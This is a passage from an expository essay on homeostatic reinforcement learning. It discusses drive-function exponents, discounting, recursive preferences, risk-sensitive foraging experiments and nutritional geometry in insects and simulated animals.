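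Bryson's rule squares the limit because it assumes an exponent of 2. If a designer raised n to 4 but kept the same weights, w would still be 2.25, but the critical value would be 4.33, so the animal would eat. For a general n, the weight should be 1 divided by the limit raised to the power n. With these weights, the animal in this example drinks at every positive n.

The rule sets the weight on effort in the same way. Suppose a heater controls the temperature of a tank that loses no heat, so the temperature changes only when the controller acts. If the largest acceptable error is 2 degrees and the largest acceptable heating rate is 0.5 degrees per hour, the weight on error is 1/4 and the weight on effort is 4. The best controller multiplies the error by the square root of the ratio of the error weight to the effort weight, so it heats at 0.25 degrees per hour for every degree of error. At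 the largest acceptable error, it heats at the largest acceptable rate. Lowering the largest acceptable error to 1 degree doubles the heating rate per degree of error.

Engineers treat these weights as provisional. Hespanha says that Bryson's rule usually gives good results but is often only the starting point for trial and error. Wolfram recommends similar starting values in the documentation for its control software and says that designers reach a good design iteratively. In a teaching video, MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, compares the weights to a choice of transport. A chief executive might take a helicopter and a student might ride a bicycle, and each choice is optimal for the person who makes it but not for everyone.

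Bryson's rule sets the weights by asking how far each variable may deviate, which is easier for people to discuss than the weights themselves. It also assumes that all limits are equally serious. If a food deficit of 6 means discomfort and a water deficit of 4 means kidney damage, giving each a contribution of 1 wrongly treats them as equally bad. A biologist might prefer to infer the weights from an animal's appetites, or to base the limits on how much each variable normally fluctuates.

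### How urgent is a growing deficit?

So far the animal has made a single choice, but urgency concerns how it spreads hardship over time. Suppose it has only one need and two possible plans. The first gives it a deficit of 4 for one step and the second a deficit of 2 for two steps, after which it is at its setpoint.

If γ is just below 1, the animal in effect compares the undiscounted sums of its drive, x^(n/m), over the steps. When n/m = 2, the sums are 16 for the first plan and 8 for the second, so the animal spreads the hardship. When n/m = 1, both sums are 4. When n/m = 1/2, the sums are 2 for the first plan and 2.83 for the second, so the animal takes all the hardship in one step.

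These sums are twice the expected drives in the earlier choice between 2 units of food for certain and a coin toss for 4 or nothing. An agent that minimises expected total drive treats a deficit that has a probability of one half the same as a deficit that is present half the time. With a single need, the ratio n/m therefore determines both the agent's attitude to risk and its willingness to spread hardship over time. If a designer makes a robot avoid gambling with its battery charge, the robot will also prefer two days of moderately low charge to one day of very low charge.

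The discount factor also affects timing. Keramati and Gutkin explain this with a one-hour walk from a hilltop to a fixed pickup point, in which height stands for drive. A walker who discounts the future hurries down and spends as long as possible at the bottom. At γ = 1, the penalty for each climb cancels the reward for an equal descent, so total reward depends only on the start and the end. An undiscounted agent would therefore be indifferent between the two plans, whatever its exponents, and to a detour that nearly killed it.

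When the discount factor γ is below 1, an animal that could remove its whole drive D now loses (1 − γ)D by waiting one step. With γ = 0.9 and n/m = 2, this loss is 0.4 at a deficit of 2 and 1.6 at a deficit of 4. With n/m = 1, the losses are 0.2 and 0.4, so doubling the deficit doubles the urgency of eating instead of quadrupling it. At γ = 0.99, all these losses are a tenth as large. An animal with n/m = 2 and a deficit of 4 would accept an effort penalty of 1 to eat one step sooner at γ = 0.9, but not at γ = 0.99.

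Discounting also gives an agent a reason to postpone a deficit. Suppose it can have a deficit of 0 now and 4 at the next step, or 2 at both. It prefers to spread the deficit only if γ is greater than 1/(2^(n/m) − 1). This threshold is lower for a steeper drive, so an agent with a larger n/m will spread the deficit at lower values of γ. The threshold is 1/3 for n/m = 2 and about 0.66 for n/m = 4/3. For n/m = 1 it is 1, so the agent postpones the deficit, just as it waited for the cold in the shivering example.

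Keramati and Gutkin make a related prediction: if an animal must accept one outcome that reduces its deviation and another that increases it by the same amount, it should take the one that reduces it first. Any drive function that rises away from the setpoint, whatever its exponents, implies this order when γ is below 1, so observing the order would not be evidence about the function's curvature.

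The unit of time causes the same problem as the unit of water. Laurencon and colleagues point out that in a model with discrete steps, the discount factor expresses only a preference for one action before another, not how long the delay lasts. If γ is 0.9 per minute, a modeller who switches to half-minute steps has to change it to about 0.95. Keeping it at 0.9 would make the animal roughly twice as impatient.

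### Separating risk from timing

Economists' standard model of saving and investment links risk and timing. It adds up discounted utility over time and uses one parameter for the curvature of utility. *Consumption and Investment in Incomplete Markets with Epstein-Zin Preferences in Infinite Horizon* (2026) explains that this parameter sets both a person's risk aversion and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily the person moves consumption from one period to another. The model therefore cannot represent someone who hates gambling but does not mind a lean year followed by a rich one.

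Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*, developed preferences that treat the two attitudes separately. *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility* (2026) gives the formula as

U_t = [(1 − β) C_t^r + β (E_t U_{t+1}^s)^(r/s)]^(1/r)

where C_t is consumption now, U_{t+1} is the value of the future as it will look one step from now, E_t is the average over what might happen, and β is the discount factor. The calculation has two stages. The exponent s first turns the uncertain future into a certainty equivalent, the sure value that the person finds exactly as good. The exponent r then combines this sure value with consumption now. Relative risk aversion is 1 − s, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). Setting s = r brings back the standard model.

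A designer could treat deficits in the same way. For a single need with deficit x_t, let hardship H be

H_t = [(1 − γ) x_t^a + γ (E_t H_{t+1}^b)^(a/b)]^(1/a)

and let the agent keep H as low as possible. If a = b, this is equivalent to minimising ordinary discounted drive with n/m = a. With a = 1 and b = 2, the agent does not mind whether hardship is spread or concentrated, apart from the effect of discounting. Yet it finds an even chance of a permanent deficit of 4 or 0 as bad as a certain permanent deficit of 2.83. Keramati and Gutkin's two exponents cannot produce this combination for a single need, because only their ratio counts.

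A drawback of the separation is that the agent starts to care about when it learns things. Suppose an animal with a = 1, b = 2 and γ = 0.5 has a deficit of 2 now and at the next step, then a permanent deficit of either 4 or 0 with equal probability. If it learns at the next step which deficit will follow, its hardship now is 2.12. If it learns one step later, when the deficit changes, its hardship now is 2.21. It would therefore give up something to learn the outcome early, even though it can do nothing to change it.

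Duffie and Epstein (1992) consider it reasonable to accept this in exchange for a "degree of separation". *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) is more critical, noting that Epstein–Zin preferences are monotone only when the two parameters are equal. Monotonicity means that a person who would prefer one plan to another however the uncertainty turned out also prefers it beforehand. Monotonicity seems a lot to give up in an agent that has to look after itself.

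The separation is also incomplete. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) recall Epstein and Zin's own warning that attitudes to the timing of news seem intertwined with both risk aversion and substitution. They discuss alternative preferences that fully separate risk aversion from substitution and ignore when news arrives, but a person with those preferences may sometimes abandon an earlier plan. *Disentangling Risk Aversion and Intertemporal Substitution Through a Reference Level* likewise cautions against reading the risk parameter in Epstein and Zin's formula as a measure of risk aversion independent of the elasticity of substitution.

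Economists accept these drawbacks where catastrophes matter. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes how these preferences are used in climate economics. If emissions could do enough damage to make future consumption very low, high risk aversion raises the estimated cost of each tonne of carbon, much as fear of fire raises what people pay for insurance. The standard model can raise risk aversion only by also changing the attitude to timing.

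For homeostatic agents, the practical obstacle is that H is no longer a sum. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) notes that Epstein–Zin preferences have no neat formula for lifetime value as a total over time, so one has to work with the recursion itself. Keramati and Gutkin's proof that seeking reward minimises drive relies on adding up discounted rewards, so it would not carry over unchanged. In *Portfolio Optimization under Recursive Utility via Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2026) nevertheless trained an investment agent on this kind of recursive objective, using algorithms that include a critic, a component that estimates the value of the current situation. Over ten splits of South Korean fund data, the agent had better returns for the risk it took and smaller worst losses than one with ordinary discounting. This shows that an agent can learn from the objective, though managing a portfolio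 involves no setpoint and no risk of starvation.

### Needs that drain at different speeds

Bodies lose water faster than they use up fat. Laurencon and colleagues object that in the original theory an agent could reach its setpoint once and then do nothing, because its internal state changed only when it acted. (Keramati and Gutkin's test of risk aversion is an exception, since it included a steady expenditure of energy.) In Laurencon and colleagues' version the internal variables drift continuously, so the agent has to keep acting to hold them in place.

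Draining can reverse the choice between food and water. In the earlier example, the deficits are 3 for food and 2 for water, with equal weights, n = 2 and m = 1. The animal eats or drinks one unit, then goes three steps without supplies before it reaches an oasis and restores both. Each step adds 1 to its water deficit and leaves its food deficit unchanged. Immediately after the choice, eating gives a drive 2 lower than drinking does. The two options are level after one step, and eating is worse by 2 after two steps and by 4 after three. If we discount these differences by γ per step and add them, the animal should drink when γ is above about 0.66 and eat when it is below.

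At n = 1, one unit of relief is worth the same at every deficit, so the animal remains indifferent however fast it dries out and however patient it is. Foresight about a steady drain changes its priorities only if the drive function is curved.

A linear drive becomes dangerous when an animal cannot replace everything it loses. Suppose water drains by one unit per step and food drains more slowly, the animal can collect only one unit of food or water per step, and water has slightly more weight. With n = 1, the best policy under the animal's drive function is to drink at every step, so its food deficit grows without limit. With n = 2, the growing hunger eventually outweighs the thirst, and the animal starts to divide its time between food and water.

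Some deficits also make themselves worse, as when a weakened animal becomes less able to find food. Such deficits count for more in the linear quadratic regulator, even when the weights are equal. Hespanha derives the lowest total cost from a starting deviation x as x′Px, where the matrix P depends on how the system behaves as well as on the weights. Take two separate variables, each with a weight of 1 on its deviation and 1 on effort. Left alone, a deviation in the first grows at a rate equal to its own size, and a deviation in the second shrinks at the same rate. P is 2.41 for the first and 0.41 for the second, so the lowest total cost of the same starting deviation is almost six times as high in the first variable.

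## Foraging under risk: does the curvature match what animals do?

A steepening drive (n > m) makes Keramati and Gutkin's agents risk-averse, which they count in its favour. Behavioural ecologists have offered animals choices between steady and variable food since about 1980, and their best-known theory only partly agrees. It holds that an animal should avoid variable food as long as it expects to meet its needs, but should gamble if it expects to starve.

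### The energy-budget rule

David Stephens derived this rule in 1981 for a small bird in winter. The bird cannot feed at night, so it needs reserves above some requirement R at dusk. It can choose between feeding options that have the same average yield but differ in variability. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, set out the derivation. If reserves at dusk follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the bird survives with probability

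1 − Φ((R − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Increasing σ moves the fraction (R − μ)/σ towards zero, which moves the probability of survival towards one half. If μ is above R, the bird starts with a better than even chance, so variability hurts it. If μ is below R, variability helps.

Suppose the bird needs 10 units at dusk. The steady option leaves it with exactly the average, and the variable option has a standard deviation of 2.

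| Average reserves at dusk | Survival, steady option | Survival, variable option |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 100% | 98% |
| 11 | 100% | 69% |
| 9 | 0% | 31% |
| 6 | 0% | 2% |

Under the energy-budget rule, a bird with a positive budget (μ above R) should therefore avoid variance, and a bird with a negative budget (μ below R) should seek it. Lim and colleagues add that the rule should be gradual, with strong preferences only when μ is near R. At averages of 14 and 6, the two options differ by only about two percentage points, so selection against the worse choice would be weak.

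Different assumptions lead to different rules. In Stephens's model, the bird makes one choice for the whole day, so it gambles only when it is more likely than not to die. Kacelnik and Bateson (1996), in *Risky Theories*, explain that gambling is less dangerous if the bird can choose repeatedly, because it can return to the steady option after a lucky run. They also describe models of animals that can starve while foraging, such as shrews, which should always avoid variance if they forage continuously and gain more than they spend on average. In a model that combines this danger with the overnight requirement, a bird should gamble only near dusk, and only if it is short of reserves.

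Keramati and Gutkin argue that animals avoid risk because rare, drastic deviations can kill them. This explanation fits the shrew, which forages continuously, but not a bird at dusk, for which a small shortfall is as deadly as a large one.

### Steepening, capped and S-shaped drives

Suppose an animal dies if its food deficit is above 6 units at nightfall. Just before dusk, it can either eat 2 units for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of 4 units and nothing. If its deficit is 9, the certain portion leaves it at 7 and it dies, while the gamble gives it a 50% chance of reaching 5 and surviving.

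With n/m = 2, the certain portion leaves a drive of 49 and the coin toss an average of 53, so the animal takes the certain portion and dies. At this ratio the difference is always 4, the variance of the coin toss, whatever the deficit. The gamble's disadvantage grows with the deficit for ratios above 2, and shrinks but never reaches zero for ratios between 1 and 2. Planning ahead doesn't remove it either, at least if later gains and losses of energy don't depend on the outcome of the toss, because a sum of drives that steepen with the deficit also steepens.

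The drive function goes wrong here because it treats a deficit of 9 as much worse than a deficit of 7, although both are fatal. Three alternatives remove or reduce that difference:

- A capped drive is the squared deficit up to 36 and stays at 36 for anything larger.
- A drive with a jump is the squared deficit up to the fatal limit of 6, and 100 beyond it.
- An S-shaped drive rises slowly at first, steepens towards the fatal limit and then levels off. The example uses Φ((x − 6)/2), where x is the deficit.

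Each entry in the table gives the drive after the certain portion, then the average drive after the coin toss.

| Deficit before eating | Squared | Capped | With a jump | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4, 8: certain | 4, 8: certain | 4, 8: certain | 0.02, 0.08: certain |
| 7 | 25, 29: certain | 25, 22.5: gamble | 25, 54.5: certain | 0.31, 0.38: certain |
| 9 | 49, 53: certain | 36, 30.5: gamble | 100, 62.5: gamble | 0.69, 0.62: gamble |
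| 12 | 100, 104: certain | 36, 36: either | 100, 100: either | 0.98, 0.92: gamble |

All three alternatives produce the switch, but the capped drive produces it too early. At a deficit of 7, the animal gambles even though the certain portion would keep it alive, because its drive at death is only 36, not much more than the 25 it has when it survives with a deficit of 5.

The S-shape also follows from the bird's situation. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, point out that a bird below the requirement may still catch up if some daylight remains. Being slightly short is therefore better than being far short, so the sharp step between life and death becomes a smooth curve.

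Keramati and Gutkin's formula can produce an S-shape if the modeller drops their condition on the exponents and the animal has a second need. With n = 2, m = 4 and a water deficit of 3, the drive rises increasingly steeply up to a food deficit of about 4.2 and less steeply beyond it. The animal therefore takes the certain portion at a food deficit of 4, as in the earlier example, but gambles at 9. However, the switching point depends on the water deficit, not on how much food the animal needs to survive.

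The link between risk aversion and the effect of hunger on the value of food holds for any smooth drive function, not just Keramati and Gutkin's, provided the animal has a single need, judges gambles by the average drive they produce and faces small stakes. If a bird gambles because its drive curve flattens as its deficit grows, it should therefore work less hard for its next seed as it gets hungrier. Measuring both behaviours in the same birds at the same deficits would test the theory much better than measuring either alone.

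### What the shape near the limit means for a designer

A robot with a steepening drive for battery charge will accept a steady trickle of power even if its battery is certain to run out before it can finish its work. In the same situation, a robot with an S-shaped drive will try an uncertain route to a better charger. That gamble may be sensible if only the robot is at stake, but if the route goes through a crowd, the designer may prefer the robot to stop and wait for someone to collect it. Observing the robot while it is well charged would not reveal which drive it has, because both drives make it cautious then.

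The drive's value at the fatal limit also determines how much risk of death an agent will accept, so a designer who picks a large round number for that value is choosing the risk too. An agent at a deficit of 6 has a drive of 36. If the value at the fatal limit is 100, the agent would accept up to a 36 per cent chance of death if it would otherwise reach its setpoint at once. Raising the value to 1,000 reduces this to 3.6 per cent.

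### Experiments with juncos and other animals

Thomas Caraco and colleagues published the best-known test in 1990. Yellow-eyed juncos, small seed-eating birds, chose between a feeding station that always gave four millet seeds and one that gave either one or seven with equal probability. At 19 °C the birds chose the variable station 37 per cent of the time on average. At 1 °C, when they needed more energy to keep warm, they chose it 60 per cent of the time.

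Caraco's group had found a similar switch in the same species in 1980, but to keep the birds' rate of intake constant, the researchers had made them wait longer after larger rewards. The variable option therefore varied in both the amount of food and the delay. The 1990 experiment avoided this problem by changing the temperature.

Kacelnik and Bateson also doubt that the birds in the 1990 experiment had enough experience of the variable option to learn its odds. Each bird had 40 trials a day for three days, and only eight of the compulsory trials each day were at the variable station. Many birds behaved similarly on all three days, so they had apparently settled on a preference after about eight experiences of the variable option. An animal would need 96 experiences to estimate an even chance to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. This is a serious objection to treating the birds as fully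 informed, but it doesn't obviously explain why temperature changed their preference.

Evidence from other species is mixed. Common shrews avoided variable numbers of mealworm segments when their energy budget was positive and preferred them when it was negative. Bumblebees avoided variable nectar after researchers added sugar to their colony's reserves, and preferred it or were indifferent after researchers removed some of the reserves. But rats in one experiment avoided variable numbers of pellets under every treatment, and pigeons in another showed no preference under any treatment.

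### How often the switch appears

Kacelnik and Bateson tabulated 59 studies of 28 species. In 22 of them, researchers varied the amount of food without manipulating the animals' energy budgets, and most of these reported risk aversion. Those results are consistent with a steepening drive, but also with the energy-budget rule if the animals expected to get enough food.

The studies that did manipulate budgets are more informative. Among those that varied amounts of food, 14 found some shift in the predicted direction and eight found a complete switch between significant risk aversion and significant risk-seeking. Kacelnik and Bateson suspect the true rate of failure is higher, because studies that find no effect are harder to publish. They also note that the birds that switched tended to be small, which would make sense if a small bird can starve overnight while a pigeon can live on its reserves.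 However, all the bird studies with variable delays used larger species, so body size is hard to separate from the type of variability.

In a 2013 review of 35 studies with manipulated budgets, Kacelnik and El Mouden judged the support for the rule weak. Lim and colleagues counted ten of the same studies as supporting the rule and eight as finding consistent risk aversion. Many of the rest found no risk aversion. Lim and colleagues are defending a version of the rule, so their count is not neutral. Even so, it is evidence against a drive that steepens everywhere, because such a drive predicts consistent risk aversion and only eight studies found it.

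Houston and Rosenström consider the general reviews of the data out of date. They list 15 studies in which animals preferred an even chance of a large or small amount to a guaranteed average of the two, including experiments on rats, pigeons, macaques, gorillas and humans. The list shows that risk-seeking is not confined to starving juncos, but it can't show how common risk-seeking is, because it includes only studies that found it.

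Reproduction could explain some of these preferences. In Houston and Rosenström's example, an animal gets a value of 0 if it starves, 5 if it survives and 7 if it also has enough food to breed. A steady option that keeps it alive but never lets it breed is worth 5. A moderately variable option that always keeps it alive and lets it breed half the time is worth 6. A highly variable option that is equally likely to leave it dead or breeding is worth only 3.5. The animal should therefore prefer moderate variance to either none or a lot. In Siberian jays, breeding birds preferred variable food and unrelated subordinates preferred steady food. A drive based only on the distance from an energy setpoint cannot represent the breeding threshold.

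There are so many models that a failure to find the switch refutes very little. Kacelnik and Bateson think this damages the theory, because a defender can always reply that the researchers tested the wrong model. Homeostatic reinforcement learning would have the same problem if its defenders chose a new drive function after every result.

### Perception, delay and learning

Animals that avoid variable amounts of food usually prefer variable delays before food. Kacelnik and Bateson explain both preferences with Weber's law, according to which the error in judging a quantity grows in proportion to its size. Suppose a starling remembers an option that gives 3 or 7 units of food. Its memory of the 3 is more precise than its memory of the 7, so the combined memory has its highest peak at 3. If the bird compares that peak with the one for a steady 5, it prefers the steady option. If the numbers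 are delays instead, the same comparison makes the variable option seem shorter, so the bird prefers it.

Lim and colleagues object that a bird using this rule would also choose a steady 5 over an even chance of 4 or 8, which averages 6. Natural selection should work against such a mistake. The explanation also predicts that animals will avoid variable amounts at every energy budget, so, like a steepening drive, it has trouble explaining the juncos' behavior.

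Homeostatic reinforcement learning can produce the preference for variable delays without Weber's law. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives after 10 steps keeps 35 per cent of its value, whereas one that is equally likely to arrive after 0 or 20 steps keeps 56 per cent on average. The exponents don't affect this preference as long as the animal's deficits stay the same while it waits. If the deficits grow quickly, a steep drive adds a large penalty to the longest wait and can reverse the preference.

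Weber's law and the energy budget may both affect risk preference. Shafir (2000), in *Risk-sensitive foraging*, found that much of the difference between experiments depends on the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the juncos' variable station it was 0.75. In an earlier experiment, bumblebees strongly preferred flowers that always held 0.1 microlitres of nectar to flowers that held 1 microlitre a tenth of the time and were otherwise empty. The coefficient for the variable flowers was 3. According to Lim and colleagues, Shafir concluded that the energy budget determines the direction of the preference and perception determines its strength. If a study changes both hunger and relative variability, researchers cannot tell which of them mattered.

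Learning from small samples can also make an animal avoid risk. After eight visits to a station that gives one or seven seeds at random, a bird has only a 27 per cent chance of having seen four of each reward. If it has had three large rewards, its average is 3.25 seeds, and a station that always gives four looks better. If it then stops visiting the variable station, it never discovers that both give the same average. *The role of beginner's luck in learning to prefer risky patches* (2013), a study of house sparrows, describes a shift in research from utility curves to models of how animals store and use experience. A simulated agent also has to learn from samples, so a curved drive is not the only possible cause of its risk aversion.

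According to Bateson (2002), an animal's attitude to variance can depend on how many feeding options it has. No drive function can reproduce this finding, because an agent that scores each option by its expected drive must rank two options the same way whether or not a third is present.

The evidence favours a steepening drive when the risk is danger rather than variable food. A meta-analysis, *Poor nutritional condition promotes high‐risk behaviours* (2020), found that poorly fed animals on average take more risks with predators and unfamiliar situations, though results varied widely between studies. With n > m, hunger raises the value of food, so a hungry animal should accept more danger to get it, provided danger is a penalty separate from the drive function. The same animal can still refuse to gamble on the size of its meal, so "hungry animals take risks" is too vague to support or refute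 a particular curvature.

### The comparison with prospect theory

Yoshida and colleagues compare the agents with prospect theory partly because the agents are loss-averse, but this loss aversion has a different form from the theory's.

With n/m = 2 and a deficit of 4, losing 2 units matters 1.67 times as much as gaining 2. For a change of 0.1 units the ratio is only 1.03, and it approaches 1 as the change gets smaller. At a deficit of 20, the ratio for 2 units is 1.11, so the hungriest animals show the least loss aversion. In prospect theory, the value curve has a kink at a reference point, usually the person's current position, so even small losses count for noticeably more than equally small gains.

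An agent with a steepening drive is also unwilling to gamble when facing losses. Keramati and Gutkin thought a more general function might make an agent willing to do so. Yoshida and colleagues keep the same power formula, so they overstate the comparison with prospect theory.

An S-shaped drive is one such generalisation, and it can produce all three features of prospect theory. Suppose an animal with the S-shaped function from the table has a deficit of 5, just short of the fatal limit. Offered 2 units for certain or a coin toss for 4 or nothing, it takes the certain gain, because that leaves a drive of 0.07, compared with an average of 0.16 for the coin toss. If it must either lose 2 units for certain or toss a coin to lose 4 or nothing, it gambles, because the certain loss leaves a drive of 0.69 and the coin toss an average of 0.62. A loss of 2 units also changes the drive 1.6 times as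 much as an equal gain.

However, for stakes of this size they occur together only at deficits between 4 and 6. At a deficit of 1, the animal accepts the certain loss. Prospect theory puts the change from caution to gambling at a person's reference point, which can move as their circumstances change. To reproduce that, the drive function would need a kink that moves with the animal's current state, so drive would depend on the animal's history as well as its internal variables.

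## Measuring weights and exponents from nutrient, salt and water intake

Unbalanced food can be used to measure a drive function without gambles, which are awkward because an animal's choice also depends on what it perceives, remembers and expects. If a food contains too much protein for its carbohydrate, an animal that gets nothing else must overeat protein, undereat carbohydrate, or do some of both. How much it eats depends on how it weighs a surplus of one nutrient against a shortage of the other, which is what the weights and the inner exponent describe.

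The biologists Stephen Simpson and David Raubenheimer developed this idea into a method called nutritional geometry. Foraging theory had generally used a single currency, usually energy, to represent all of nutrition. Raubenheimer and Simpson (1997) called instead for an approach that would reduce the many interactions in nutrition to a few manageable parameters, in *Integrative models of nutrient balancing*.

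### Where an animal stops eating

*Nutrigonometry IV* (Morimoto, 2023) explains the standard experiment. Researchers plot the protein an animal has eaten on one axis and the carbohydrate on the other. A food with fixed proportions of the two can only move the animal along a straight line from the origin, called a nutritional rail. Other animals of the same species choose freely between foods, and the amounts they settle on are the intake target, which serves as the setpoint.

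An animal that minimises its drive eats until another bite would no longer lower it, which happens where the rail just touches an equal-drive contour. The stopping points on different rails lie on different contours, since a badly unbalanced food leaves the animal with a higher drive than a nearly balanced one. But each stopping point gives the slope of one contour, and the slopes from several rails together give the contours' shape.

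Suppose each bite contains a units of protein and b units of carbohydrate, and the animal is already over its protein target but still short of carbohydrate. Another tiny bite adds to the protein surplus x_p and reduces the carbohydrate deficit x_c. The animal stops when the harm equals the benefit, which for n above 1 means

x_p/x_c = (b w_c / (a w_p))^(1/(n−1))

The same formula holds for a carbohydrate-rich food, where x_p is the deficit and x_c is the surplus. The outer exponent m cancels, as it did in the choice between eating and drinking.

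The table applies the formula to an animal with a target of 100 mg each of protein and carbohydrate. Each entry gives the amount of protein, then carbohydrate, that the animal has eaten when it stops.

| Drive function | Food with protein and carbohydrate 2:1 | Food with protein and carbohydrate 1:2 |
|---|---|---|
| n = 1, equal weights | 100, 50 | 50, 100 |
| n = 2, equal weights | 120, 60 | 60, 120 |
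| n = 4, equal weights | 128, 64 | 64, 128 |
| Very large n, equal weights | 133, 67 | 67, 133 |
| n = 2, carbohydrate weight doubled | 133, 67 | 56, 111 |
| Carbohydrate only | 200, 100 | 50, 100 |

Biologists call such patterns rules of compromise, and three of the rows match rules they had already named. Under the closest-distance rule (n = 2), the animal stops at the point on the rail nearest to its target. Under the equal-distance rule (very large n), the surplus of one nutrient equals the deficit of the other. Under the no-interaction rule, the animal regulates one nutrient and ignores the other, as if the ignored nutrient had a weight of zero. Cheng, Simpson and Raubenheimer had argued in *A geometry of regulatory scaling* that the no-interaction rule is the limit of the closest-distance rule as the weight on one nutrient grows.

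Intake of a single food is not enough to separate the weights from the exponent. On the protein-rich food, an animal with n = 2 and a doubled carbohydrate weight stops eating at the same point as one with equal weights and a very large n. On the carbohydrate-rich food, they stop at different points. Across foods, a plot of log(x_p/x_c) against log(b/a) is a straight line with slope 1/(n−1), and its height gives the ratio of the weights. Changing the units of one nutrient shifts the line but not its slope, so the exponent is the more reliable measurement.

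### Locusts, caterpillars and flies

Simpson and Raubenheimer compared two locusts, *Locusta migratoria*, a specialist that eats a narrow range of plants, and *Schistocerca gregaria*, a generalist. Each animal received one of five foods, with protein and carbohydrate in ratios from 1:5 to 5:1. Morimoto reanalysed the averages by measuring, at each stopping point, the angle between the line back to the origin and the line to the target. If animals stop at the point on the rail closest to the target, the angle is 90 degrees on every food, because the shortest line from a point to a rail meets the rail at a right angle. A smaller angle means the animal ate past that point.

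For *Locusta* the angles were between 80 and 98 degrees, so n = 2 with equal weights fits fairly well. For *Schistocerca* they were 59 and 66 degrees on the two most unbalanced foods (5:1 and 1:5), and 67 and 72 on the 2:1 and 1:2 foods. The equal-distance rule predicts 56 degrees for the first pair and 72 for the second, whereas n = 4 with equal weights predicts 71 and 78. *Schistocerca*, the generalist, therefore behaves as though its exponent were well above 4. The comparison is only suggestive, because Morimoto read the averages off a published graph, simulated the measurement errors and ran no statistical test on the locusts.

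Data from African armyworm caterpillars (*Spodoptera exempta*) illustrate how the function could be fitted to one species. The caterpillars tolerated a surplus of carbohydrate but not of protein. Their angles of 48 degrees on the 1:5 food and 54 degrees on the 1:2 food imply that they accepted about 1.3 and 1.9 mg of surplus carbohydrate, respectively, for every missing milligram of protein. With these numbers, the formula gives n of about 3.5 and a protein weight about ten times the carbohydrate weight. The fitted function predicts angles of 100 degrees on the 2:1 food and 89 degrees on the 5:1 food. The measured averages were 84 and 82 degrees, and both predictions fall within the 95 per cent confidence intervals.

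That is encouraging, but the intervals are very wide. If the angle on the 1:2 food varies across its interval while the other angle stays fixed, the estimate of n ranges from 1.6 to infinity. The caterpillars clearly put more weight on protein, but how steeply they do so is almost unknown.

No choice of exponents or weights reproduces how much fruit flies eat when their food contains carbohydrate but no protein. When they can choose, flies eat protein and carbohydrate in a ratio of 1:4. On the protein-free food, eating cannot change a fly's protein deficit, so for any finite n and any positive weights the drive is lowest when the fly has eaten exactly its carbohydrate target. Morimoto's average angle for this food was 134 degrees, which means the flies stopped at roughly three quarters of the target. A term for the balance between the two nutrients might account for this, or the flies may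 have been in too poor a condition to eat more.

The formula also assumes that a surplus is as bad as an equal deficit. *Evolving Nutritional Strategies in the Presence of Competition*, a simulation study, mentions a ground beetle whose egg production responds asymmetrically to protein and fat. If the beetle's appetite reflects that asymmetry, fitting a symmetrical function would give a misleading exponent.

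### A rule of compromise may come from somewhere else

Specialists tend towards closest distance and generalists towards equal distance. *Using nutritional geometry to define the fundamental macronutrient niche*, a study of the pharaoh ant, attributes this to what the animals can expect to eat next. A generalist can overeat one nutrient today because it will probably find a complementary food tomorrow, while a specialist can't expect to. *Schistocerca* could therefore have the same drive-function contours as *Locusta* but expect different food later. An animal that expects carbohydrate-poor food later has reason to eat extra carbohydrate now, whatever its exponent.

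The body's chemistry can have the same effect. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated animals in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*. Each animal was a four-legged robot in a physics simulator, and it had to learn to control its eight joints while looking for red and blue food balls. It had two imaginary nutrients, one for each colour. In every version, the drive was the sum of the nutrients' squared deviations from their setpoints (n = 2, m = 1), with small penalties for bad posture and effort. An animal died if either deviation grew too large.

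After training, the researchers froze what each animal had learned and tested it on single foods with different mixtures of the nutrients, as in the insect experiments. They obtained all three rules by changing the metabolism:

- For closest distance, both nutrients drained at a constant rate and rose when the animal ate.
- For no interaction, the body discarded any change in the red nutrient at once, so its deviation never changed.
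- For equal distance, the body converted a surplus of one nutrient to cover a deficit of the other.

The last version matters most for measurement because a biologist who applied the slope formula to that animal's meals would conclude that n was very large, when it was 2. Conversion makes the two nutrients partly interchangeable, so the animal mainly regulates their total. Real animals can turn protein into glucose, so this may also happen in *Schistocerca*. To find out, a researcher would have to measure what the body does with the surplus as well as intake.

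Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues also kept the closest-distance metabolism and changed the weights, from 1:1 up to 16:1 in favour of the blue nutrient. As the weight on blue grew, the animals controlled blue more tightly and red more loosely, and their intake shifted gradually from a closest-distance towards a no-interaction pattern. Cheng and colleagues had predicted this shift from geometry, and here it appeared in animals that were learning to walk. On some foods, though, too few animals survived for the researchers to report an average.

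Past learning also seems to have affected how much the animals ate. With equal weights, they ate more than the theory predicts when given foods rich in the red nutrient. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues suggest that the animals had learned to go to blue balls when they lacked blue, and kept doing so in the test, where the blue balls contained mostly red. The stopping points did not quite match the drive function, even though it was known exactly in this case.

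### Fitting a model to sodium appetite

Rats normally avoid strong salt solutions but drink them eagerly when they lack sodium. Sodium is a convenient need to study because researchers can create the deficit with a drug that makes the body excrete salt. In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) fitted Keramati and Gutkin's theory to an experiment by Fortin and Roitman. Sodium-depleted rats had ten minutes with two bottles, one containing sodium chloride and the other either potassium chloride or lithium chloride. Lithium chloride tastes like sodium but does not relieve the deficit.

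Every 15 seconds, a simulated rat drinks from one of the bottles or does nothing. It uses the taste to estimate how much a drink will raise its sodium level, and corrects the estimate with experience. It also stores a value for each action, and a choice parameter β sets how consistently it picks the action with the highest value.

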